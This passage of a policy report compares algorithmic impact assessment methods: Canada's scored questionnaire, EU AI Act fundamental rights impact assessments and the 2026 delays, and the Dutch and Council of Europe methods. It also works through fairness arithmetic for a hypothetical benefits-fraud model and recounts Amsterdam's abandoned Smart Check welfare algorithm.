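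One remedy would be to place any system with an answer of "very high impact" or "irreversible" in at least Level III, regardless of its total score or mitigation credit. Harmless answers could then no longer offset a grave one, and the tool would stay just as quick to use.

Some harms do not fit on a numerical scale. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system that must work almost equally well for different groups. A limit on the difference in accuracy does not capture the distress of someone the system repeatedly misidentifies. The Canadian questionnaire also has no scored question about how high a model's error rate is, so a benefits model that wrongly flags 700 people out of 1,000 could receive the same score as one that wrongly flags 100.

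### Who chooses the answers

Departments score their own systems and must be ready to supply evidence on request. The Secretariat's team will comment on a draft, but Kaye found that departments do not have to work with that team. Deshaies told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved since 2019 but still varied. IT departments often ran the early assessments, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to judge a system's effects on people.

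A team can also see how its answers affect the result. The earlier version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, shows a running score on its front page, and staff can use the tool as many times as they need. Their answers stay on their own computers, where the central government cannot see them. This lets a team check how a design change would affect its duties, but also try softer answers until the level drops. Only the final version becomes public.

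Another weakness is the treatment of missing information. The Government of Canada instructs staff to "select the lowest score option for the question" when an answer is unknown. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unconfirmed safeguard earns no points, but incautious for risk questions, since an unknown risk gets the lowest available score.

Suppose the benefits agency bought its model and does not know whether it combines several data sources or exchanges data with the vendor's other systems. In the version that Employment and Social Development Canada used, a "yes" to each question was worth four points. The agency would follow the instruction and answer "no" to both. If "no" is worth nothing, its score would fall from 90 to 82, which is 49% of the maximum, and the model would move from Level III to Level II only because the agency knew less about it. Agencies are most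 likely to lack this information about systems they bought, so the instruction tends to lower the scores of the systems they understand least.

The 2025 wording partly addresses this by letting staff answer "Unsure" when they do not know whether the training data represents the clients or contains biases that could lead to discrimination. They must explain why they are unsure. Most other risk questions still lack this option. A safer rule would give every unknown risk the highest score until the department has an answer. This would also give departments that buy their systems a reason to press vendors for information.

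Many questions set no standard for even an honest, well-informed team to meet. A team earns points for having a process to test for bias, regardless of how much bias the test finds. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that people implementing it had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet", but that nobody had developed one (testimony on openparliament.ca).

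### The case for a score

A fixed score makes some kinds of inconsistency harder. US agencies decide in their own words whether a use is high-impact, and two parts of the Justice Department gave different ratings to the same tool for scoring prisoners. Two Canadian departments with the same system could also disagree, but only by answering particular questions differently, and a reader could find out which ones.

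Scoring is also quick. The earlier version of the questionnaire had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes. The current one has 106, and gathering the information takes far longer than entering it, but a small team can still get a provisional result before spending much on the system. A full rights analysis of every minor tool would take lawyers and specialists away from riskier systems.

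The strongest argument for a score is that duties follow from it automatically. A manager whose project is rated Level III cannot waive the requirement that a human make the final decision. Hall described the score to Kaye as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. Without a score, officials would have to negotiate the safeguards for each project, often with colleagues who want to launch it. The automatic link also makes small scoring errors important, since one doubtful point can remove several duties at once.

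Publishing the answers corrects some of this. Anyone can add up the employment insurance model's points, see how few came from its effects on people, and notice the contradiction about its connections. Publishing only "Level I" would have revealed none of that. The score is useful mainly as a starting point for reading the answers.

### Matrices and the international standard

Many organisations use a likelihood-by-severity matrix instead of a questionnaire. They rate each possible harm for likelihood and severity, often from one to five, and multiply the two ratings. For the benefits model, delayed payments to honest applicants are almost certain and moderately serious, so they might score 5 × 3 = 15. A leak of investigation files is unlikely but very serious, and might score 1 × 5 = 5.

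The matrix keeps these harms separate, so a good answer about data security cannot offset a bad one about delayed payments. It also makes staff think about likelihood, which the Canadian tool barely separates from severity. The earlier Canadian questions covered the effects a decision "will likely" have, while the 2025 questions cover those it "could" have. The new wording draws attention to rare but serious outcomes without recording how rare they are.

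But a matrix depends even more on judgement. Staff choose which harms to list, and a harm that nobody thinks of gets no score. The multiplication is also less precise than it looks, because a harm rated four is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated two. The Canadian questionnaire at least makes every team consider the same subjects. In other testimony on openparliament.ca, Casovan suggested a matrix that would combine a system's context of use with a standard definition of high risk. That would give teams less room to invent their own scales.

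ISO/IEC 42005:2025, the international standard on AI system impact assessment, gives guidance on organising and documenting an assessment. It covers the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, its data, the people it affects, and its likely benefits and harms. It has no fixed scoring system, so organisations set their own impact scales and thresholds for sensitive uses. This flexibility suits a standard that both a hospital and a bank might follow. A benefits agency could use it to write a fuller account of harm than Canada's questionnaire produces, but that account would not automatically trigger any safeguards.

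## Assessing effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a written account of harms, called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), rather than a points score like the one Canada's questionnaire produces. The rights are mainly those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, equal treatment, social assistance and a fair trial. Article 27 lists what the account must contain but provides no method for judging how serious a harm is, so lawyers and human rights bodies have developed their own.

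### Who must assess

The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act's preamble gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services, according to the excerpt in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. A charity that allocates social housing for a city could therefore have to carry out a FRIA.

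The duty applies only to systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, and it excludes those used for critical infrastructure, such as water supply. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, is high-risk under a different provision, so a public hospital that uses such a device does not need a FRIA unless Annex III also lists the use. An agency also needs no FRIA for a system that its vendor has validly exempted from the high-risk category.

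### The required contents

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* sets out six items. The last column shows what the hypothetical benefits agency might write for each.

| Item | What the deployer must describe | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The model scores every application, and investigators open the 1,000 with the highest scores |
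| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their children, especially recent immigrants and lone parents |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | Late payments and unequal scrutiny |
| (e) | Human oversight, following the instructions for use | Investigators can release a flagged application at once |
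| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Suspend the model, pay what it owes and hear complaints within two weeks |

Item (f) concerns harm that has already happened. Apart from human oversight, the list does not expressly require the agency to reduce any risk before launch. The agency also does not have to rate the risks, show that it needs the model or explain why it rejected alternatives. It could therefore comply with Article 27 even if it predicted 700 late payments a year and only described its complaints desk in response.

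The deployer also chooses which rights to assess. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others too. They also examine whether FRIAs protect vulnerable people and those who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A benefits agency that checks immigrants and lone parents separately could miss a model that mostly flags immigrant lone mothers.

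Article 27 does not oblige the agency to consult the people affected. According to the preamble, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

### Timing, updates and notification

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. This saves work, but the provider may not know, for example, that the agency withholds payment during an investigation. The preamble describes deployers as best placed to understand how they will use a system.

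The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six items has changed or gone out of date, but there is no fixed review date. Because the duty depends on the deployer's own judgment, an agency that never checks who is applying may not notice that its list of affected groups is wrong.

The deployer must also notify the national market surveillance authority of the results and send it the completed template. This authority supervises AI systems on the market. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval before launch. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when the authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

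### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the official text of the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 27 was due to apply. It delayed the requirements for Annex III systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), until 2 December 2027.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use by that date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits agency launched its model in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could run the model for more than two and a half years without a FRIA, though it would still need a DPIA. If it launched the model a month later, it would have to complete the FRIA first.

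Under the regulation's preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a product, later units of the same type and model get the same grace period if the design stays the same. An agency that buys such a product in 2029 could therefore argue that it has until August 2030 to write a FRIA. That argument is open to dispute, because the preamble mainly concerns providers, while the FRIA requirement depends on the deployer's first use. But the argument could still make old designs attractive to buyers who want to avoid the paperwork.

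The amendments also rewrote paragraph 4, on reusing a DPIA. Under the 2024 wording, if a DPIA already met one of Article 27's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it, which a deployer could read as meaning that a short supplement to the DPIA was enough. Under the new wording, the deployer "may" refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. Reuse is optional, and the FRIA must still cover all six items. Online copies of the Act differ. Mishcon de Reya's copy has the 2024 wording, while artificialintelligenceact.eu has the new wording followed immediately by the old.

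### The official template

Article 27 also requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement the Act, to write a template questionnaire. As of December 2026, the template exists only as a draft. The Commission announced the draft on 16 November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the final version, which the AI Office also plans to offer as an online tool.

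ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on conducting a FRIA. The consultation meets the first request. An explanatory notice published with the draft partly meets the second, since it covers which deployers must conduct a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

The draft follows the structure of Article 27's list. That should stop deployers from leaving out an item, but they will still need a way to tell minor risks from serious ones.

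### Mantelero's method

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, designed a method to fit Article 27. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, takes one right at a time and considers four aspects of the possible harm:

- Probability is how likely the harm is to occur.
- Exposure is how many of the people concerned it could reach.
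- Gravity is how badly it would affect them.
- Effort is how hard it would be for them to overcome the harm.

Probability and exposure determine the likelihood of harm, while gravity and effort determine its severity. The deployer then chooses mitigations and rates the risk to the right again to find the residual risk.

Mantelero has since adapted the method for researchers who apply for EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is advice prepared for the European Commission's research department, and it states that it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates each right as low, medium, high or very high, without converting the ratings into numbers. An annex to the note gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter, which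 could help a team spot rights it would otherwise overlook. The note cites only the 2024 version of the AI Act, so it does not cover the new dates.

Leaving out numbers prevents the problem Canada's questionnaire has with unlike harms. A very high risk to equal treatment stays very high even if the system poses almost no risk to ten other rights. The deployer can weigh the harm against the system's benefits only after rating each right.

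### The Dutch and Council of Europe methods

Assessments using the Dutch government's tool for discussing algorithms and rights (IAMA, from its Dutch initials) include weighing an algorithm's benefits against its infringement of rights. In the 2022 version, the team goes through seven steps for each right. It identifies the right, looks for specific legislation and judges how seriously the algorithm would infringe the right. It then states the algorithm's objective and considers whether the algorithm would achieve it, whether a less intrusive method would also achieve it, and whether the objective justifies the infringement. A court examining a limit on a right would ask much the same questions. A benefit can therefore outweigh even a serious infringement, but only if the algorithm works and the agency has no less intrusive alternative.

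In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its own non-binding method, HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment). It covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on individual rights. For example, it would cover a benefits system so opaque that judges could no longer review its decisions properly. A team starts with the context in which it will use the system, plans how to involve the people affected, assesses the risks and writes a mitigation plan. It judges each risk by its probability and by the scale, scope and reversibility of the harm.

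In HUDERIA's mitigation plan, the team should first try to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and should compensate them only if nothing else works. Compensation goes to the people who suffered the harm, so money saved for taxpayers does not count as compensation. But governments can adapt the scales and thresholds, and HUDERIA has no general rule on how large a benefit must be to justify a remaining risk.

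In a 2024 article, Mantelero criticises the 2022 IAMA and a 2021 proposal for HUDERIA. The Council of Europe has since adopted the final HUDERIA method, and the Dutch government revised the IAMA in February 2026, so his criticisms may no longer fully apply.

Rating the harm first, as Mantelero does, has the practical advantage of putting it on record before anyone argues that a system's savings justify it. Savings from fraud detection come as a sum in euros, unlike the distress of a family under suspicion. A team that discusses both at once may be tempted to soften its rating of the harm to fit a decision it has already made.

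This still allows trade-offs. The Charter lets governments limit most rights by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, cannot be limited. The methods therefore differ more over when a team may start counting benefits than over whether benefits can ever justify a harm.

### Rating the benefits model

Suppose that 2,000 of the benefits agency's 20,000 applicants are recent immigrants. The agency runs its model on last year's applications and finds that 280 of the 700 honest applicants the model flags are recent immigrants. The model would wrongly flag 14% of recent immigrants but only 2.3% of everyone else.

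The agency then plans four mitigations:

1. It removes nationality and any close substitutes for it from the model's inputs and retrains the model.
2. It chooses 200 of the 1,000 investigations at random instead of by score.
3. It pays flagged applicants on the normal date and later reclaims only what they were not entitled to.
4. It tells applicants why it is investigating them, hears them before it refuses a claim and finishes within six weeks.

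The ratings below use Mantelero's four levels. They are judgements, and another team could defend different ones.

| Right | Likelihood before | Severity before | Likelihood after | Severity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | High | Medium | High |
| Social assistance | Medium | Very high | Low | Medium |
| Good administration | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

**Non-discrimination.** The likelihood is initially high because the disparity already appeared in the trial, and it affects one recent immigrant in seven. The severity is high because an investigation delays a family's money and treats the family as suspects. The harm is also hard to put right because nobody can discover the pattern from their own file. In a second trial, after the changes, 130 of the 750 honest applicants under investigation are recent immigrants, which is 6.5% of the group, compared with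 3.4% of everyone else. The gap has narrowed, but recent immigrants are still almost twice as likely to face a needless investigation, and they still cannot detect the disparity from their own files.

Late payments of social assistance are certain to occur, but they affect only 3.5% of applicants, so the likelihood is medium. A family without savings may be unable to pay rent when a payment is late, and paying the arrears later does not reverse an eviction. Paying on time removes most of this risk, but an investigator could still wrongly conclude that a family committed fraud and demand the money back.

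The right to good administration includes fair treatment within a reasonable time, a hearing before an adverse decision, and reasons for that decision. The Charter's article on this right binds only EU institutions, but national bodies must follow similar principles when they apply EU law, and national administrative law often imposes them too. Under the original plan, flagged applicants would hear nothing. The fourth mitigation largely fixes this, although investigators may still be unable to explain why an application scored so high.

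The mitigations also affect one another, which a team would miss if it rated each right only once. If one applicant in 20 commits fraud, the 200 random investigations will involve about 190 honest people. If 30% of the other 800 files are fraudulent, they will involve another 560. The number of honest applicants under investigation rises from 700 to 750, and the agency catches 250 frauds instead of 300. Random selection reduces discrimination but exposes slightly more families to a delay, so the agency also needs to pay on time.

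The ratings also depend on which group the agency uses to calculate percentages. The 280 recent immigrants flagged by mistake are 14% of their group but only 1.4% of all applicants. A team could lower its exposure rating by using the larger group instead of improving the model, so the assessment should state which group each rating is based on.

The agency has to justify the discrimination risk that remains after the mitigations separately, and cannot excuse it with good results on social assistance. The model does serve its purpose, since 1,000 random investigations would catch only about 50 frauds. But if a simpler version that compares declared income with tax records would catch 230 and flag immigrants no more often than others, the agency could hardly call the first version necessary. It could catch nearly as much fraud without the disparity. Under Article 27, the agency could still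 notify the authority and launch the first version.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is written mainly for public authorities. It addresses this gap by making the assessment inform the decision on whether to deploy the system at all. The benefits agency would then compare the two versions before signing a contract for either.

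### Trials of the methods

Catalonia has gone furthest in making Mantelero's approach usable by officials. He led a working group of DPD en xarxa, a community of data protection officers, that developed a FRIA model. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, he stressed the need to apply the model to real cases. In October 2026, APDCAT released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). In the Netherlands, public bodies had used the 2022 IAMA on at least 15 algorithms by 2024.

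In FRA (2025), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency studied how organisations currently assess high-risk AI. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the agency's researchers interviewed developers, vendors and users in fields that included public benefits. Interviews are a good way to find out how staff understand rights, but they don't reliably measure how many hours an assessment takes or whether it makes a system less harmful.

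The AI Office's test could help with this. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and those selected will apply the draft template to one of their own systems. The European Commission wants a balanced mix of uses, organisations and countries. The cost of completing the template will not be known until they have done so. The most useful results would include the staff hours spent, the mitigations that deployers added because of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and the number of projects they changed or dropped because of it.

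### Whether the FRIA duplicates the DPIA

A benefits agency in the EU already has to write a DPIA, so its staff may reasonably object to a second assessment of the same model. The two documents share a lot of material. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), adopted for consultation in March 2026, begins with who is responsible for the processing, which personal data they use and for what purposes. Much of this would also serve in a FRIA. A DPIA must also look beyond privacy, and in some respects it demands more than Article 27 does.

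| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the system | Must assess necessity and proportionality | No express requirement |
| Measures | Must address the risks | Must describe human oversight and the response if risks materialise |
| Affected people | Agency must seek their views where appropriate | Agency could involve them, according to the preamble |
| Regulator | Agency must consult the data protection authority before it starts if a high risk remains | Agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whatever the risk |

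The case for the FRIA therefore rests largely on how organisations write DPIAs in practice. Mantelero's 2026 note argues that DPIAs pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. It adds, in a passage Rijo quotes, that justifying a decision in data protection terms largely obscures the reasoning about other rights. For the benefits model, a DPIA could correctly conclude that the agency collects the data lawfully, stores it securely and deletes it on time, yet barely mention the 700 families waiting for their money.

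This is a good reason to analyse each right separately, but a weaker one for having two documents. Staff who overlook social assistance in a DPIA may overlook it in a FRIA too, especially now that they can copy sections from one to the other. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two. The agency describes the project, its personal data and its AI system once, then works out separately whether it needs each assessment. This saves staff from repeating the description, but the template is still 64 pages long.

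For the benefits model, the agency could refer to its DPIA for the data sources, retention periods and access controls. It would probably have to write new sections on late payments, the uneven flagging of immigrants and applicants' chance to respond. If its FRIA was almost all cross-references, the market surveillance authority would have good reason to check whether anyone had considered those issues.

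## Testing the system before it is used

The ratings in a rights assessment depend on how often the model is wrong and whom its mistakes affect. An agency can find this out only by testing. It needs to measure the model's accuracy on the agency's own cases, the error rates for separate groups of applicants, and the same figures for the process the model would replace. It also needs to run a pilot, with written conditions for stopping.

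### Right and wrong flags

Suppose the benefits agency tests a new version of its model that flags every application above a set score, instead of the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. The test uses 20,000 past applications, of which 4% contain an irregularity, meaning fraud or an honest mistake that affects the payment. The new version flags 60% of these and wrongly flags 8% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
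|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| In order | 1,536 | 17,664 | 19,200 |
| **Total** | **2,016** | **17,984** | **20,000** |

Only 480 of the 2,016 flags are correct, which gives the model a precision of about 24%. Precision is low because there are 24 applications in order for every irregular one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many wrong flags. The agency's investigators can examine only 1,000 files closely a year, about half the number flagged.

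Overall accuracy makes the model look much better. It classifies 18,144 applications correctly, or 91%, but a model that never flagged anyone would be right 96% of the time.

Precision also varies from place to place, because it depends on the share of applications that are irregular. If that share were 20%, the same catch rate and error rate would give 2,400 correct flags and 1,280 incorrect ones, a precision of 65%. A vendor could truthfully report that figure from another city, and the agency would still get 24%. The test therefore has to use local applications, with regular and irregular ones in their real proportions.

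Past files are an incomplete test, however, because the agency normally knows the outcome only for files that investigators opened. It would not know about most of the 320 missed cases. To estimate their number, it has to investigate a random sample that includes unflagged applications, ideally without telling investigators the scores. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 irregular applications. If the model caught 24 of those, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%.

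The recorded outcomes may also be biased. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, points out that some groups may make more honest mistakes, for example because Dutch is not their first language. If those mistakes are recorded as fraud, the model will learn to flag people in these groups. Weerts also cites an investigation of the Dutch student finance agency, whose staff had selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. A model that copied this pattern could score well when tested against the staff's decisions.

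### Wrongful flags in two groups

The 8% error rate is an average. Suppose 5,000 of the applicants are lone parents and 15,000 are not, and that 4% of applications in each group are irregular. That leaves 4,800 lone parents and 14,400 others whose applications are in order. If the model wrongly flags 14% of these lone parents and 6% of the others, that is 672 lone parents and 864 others.

Lone parents make up 25% of applicants but 44% of the wrongly flagged. An honest lone parent is more than twice as likely to be flagged as another honest applicant. If the model catches 60% of irregularities in both groups, its precision is also lower for lone parents, at 15% against 29% for other applicants. Narrowing the gap in wrongful flags would also narrow the gap in precision, so the agency does not have to choose between them.

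Smaller groups are harder to test. If the sample includes 50 honest lone parents who are also recent immigrants, and the model flags seven, the rate is again 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Significance tests show whether chance could explain a gap, but Weerts warns against relying on them alone. With thousands of cases, even a 0.1-percentage-point difference can be statistically significant, and someone still has to judge whether it matters.

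The agency should also look into what may explain a gap. In a hypothetical example from Weerts, software selects 60% of male job applicants and 33% of women. The gap shrinks to ten points among applicants with little work experience and disappears among those with a lot. The benefits agency could similarly compare lone parents with other applicants whose incomes change as often. The comparison would help explain the gap, but it would not by itself justify using income changes as a sign of fraud.

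### When fairness measures conflict

The choice becomes harder when irregularities are more common in one group. Suppose 400 of the 800 irregular applications come from lone parents (8% of that group) and 400 from everyone else (2.7%). The agency could choose between two versions of the model. Each catches 60% of the irregularities in both groups and wrongly flags 1,536 people in total.

| Version and group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongful-flag rate | Precision |
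|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates: lone parents | 240 | 368 | 8% | 39% |
| Equal error rates: others | 240 | 1,168 | 8% | 17% |
| Equal precision: lone parents | 240 | 768 | 17% | 24% |
| Equal precision: others | 240 | 768 | 5% | 24% |

When error rates are equal, honest people are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to, but a flag on a lone parent is more than twice as likely to be right as a flag on anyone else. Equal precision makes flags equally likely to be right for every group, but honest lone parents are then three times as likely as other honest people to be flagged.

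The conflict follows from how precision is calculated. If *p* is the share of a group's applications that are irregular (its base rate), *c* the share of those that the model catches and *w* the wrongful-flag rate, then:

precision = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If *c* and *w* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, precision must also differ, unless the model catches nothing or never wrongly flags anyone. To equalise both precision and the wrongful-flag rate, the agency would have to accept different catch rates. In this example, a model that caught 60% of irregularities among other applicants would have to catch 19% among lone parents.

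The agency cannot calculate which measure to prefer. Equal precision suits an investigator who wants every flag to be equally good evidence. But mistaken investigations harm honest applicants, which is a good reason for a benefits agency to put the wrongful-flag rate first. The base rates are less reliable than the rest of the arithmetic, because the 8% may partly reflect how closely investigators have watched lone parents.

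Passing a fairness test does not make a model lawful either. Weerts stresses that these measures never replace a court's own assessment. Under Dutch equal treatment law, a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

### The existing process and the pilot

Whether a precision of 24% is good enough depends partly on how well investigators do now. Irregularities would turn up in 4% of files chosen at random. If investigators now find them in 15% of the files they open, the model is better than current practice, but if they find them in 30%, it is worse. The agency should also break down the investigators' mistakes by group. Otherwise it might reject a flawed model in favour of investigators who treat lone parents even worse, or excuse the model by assuming that investigators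 treat them worse.

Old files cannot show how staff will respond to the scores or whether this year's applicants resemble last year's, so the agency also needs a pilot on live applications. It should set the conditions for stopping before the pilot starts. For example, it could decide to stop if, after 500 flags, fewer than 20% are right, or if honest lone parents are more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as other honest applicants. It should also set the number of cases needed to judge each condition and name the official who will decide whether to stop. Without such limits, a team that has spent years on a model can keep asking for more time, and its opponents can demand more certainty than any test could provide. The agency can use the same measures to monitor the model after launch.

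### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model, unusually thoroughly and then abandoned it. The city began designing it in 2019 to help decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains how it obtained the model and its test results through a public records request. It worked on the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

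Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and referred suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find irregularities in a larger share of them. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back.

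The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The system's training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

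The city chose to measure fairness by the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure differs slightly from the wrongful-flag rate, which divides by only the people in the group whose applications are in order.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

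| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Judging from the figures, human reviewers considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating, so the base rates differed. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which developers rarely do, and found that the caseworkers tended to make the opposite mistakes,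 wrongly flagging more women and Dutch nationals.

To correct for nationality, the developers reweighted the training data so that nationality was less strongly linked to irregularity. Among applications worth investigating, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. They did the reverse among the other applications.

On the city's chosen measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents, which the city had not examined. When base rates differ, a model cannot be completely equal on every measure, but one that is far from equal can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict between measures when it describes it as mathematically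 guaranteed in such cases.

### Objections from welfare recipients' representatives

In late 2021, the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. Its main objections, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, were that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that processing applicants' personal data in this way to catch a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate, and that transparency and democratic control were lacking. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

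The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city completed a DPIA and the Dutch government's rights assessment (IAMA). Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. That explanation does not address the council's point about proportionality, which would apply even to a model that treated every group equally.

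Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that reweighting might help people with a migration background overall while the model still treated women among them unfairly. The developers could then correct the bias against these women and find the same problem in a smaller group. Such biases would be hard to detect because each group has fewer cases than the last.

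### The pilot and the decision to stop

Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the pilot ran from April to August 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. The application form described the model and let people opt out, but nobody did. For each flagged application, staff worked through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to refer it to an investigator.

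This time the bias was reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, but the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed.

The city gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt likewise reports that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. The published accounts do not settle the disagreement. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could not compare the two on bias during the pilot.

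The model flagged too many ordinary applications, probably because the developers had trained it on files of which more than half were worth investigating, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

Some of that bias may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the pilot may have been too small to establish whether the model discriminated against women.

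In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter from that October, the city's executive had accepted its audit office's advice to talk to the city council about ruling out bias and the trade-offs involved, but by then the pilot was over. If the city had agreed a limit on bias beforehand, it could have either stopped on the evidence or justified a longer trial, such as the extra 12 months that de Koning wanted.

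Stopping was still defensible because the city had promised a fairer process and could not show that it had one, and further testing would have put real applicants at risk. Council members agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that going back to the old process was itself a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

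*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use but still reflects the tests from before the pilot. It says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and does not mention the bias that appeared in the pilot.

### What vendors disclose

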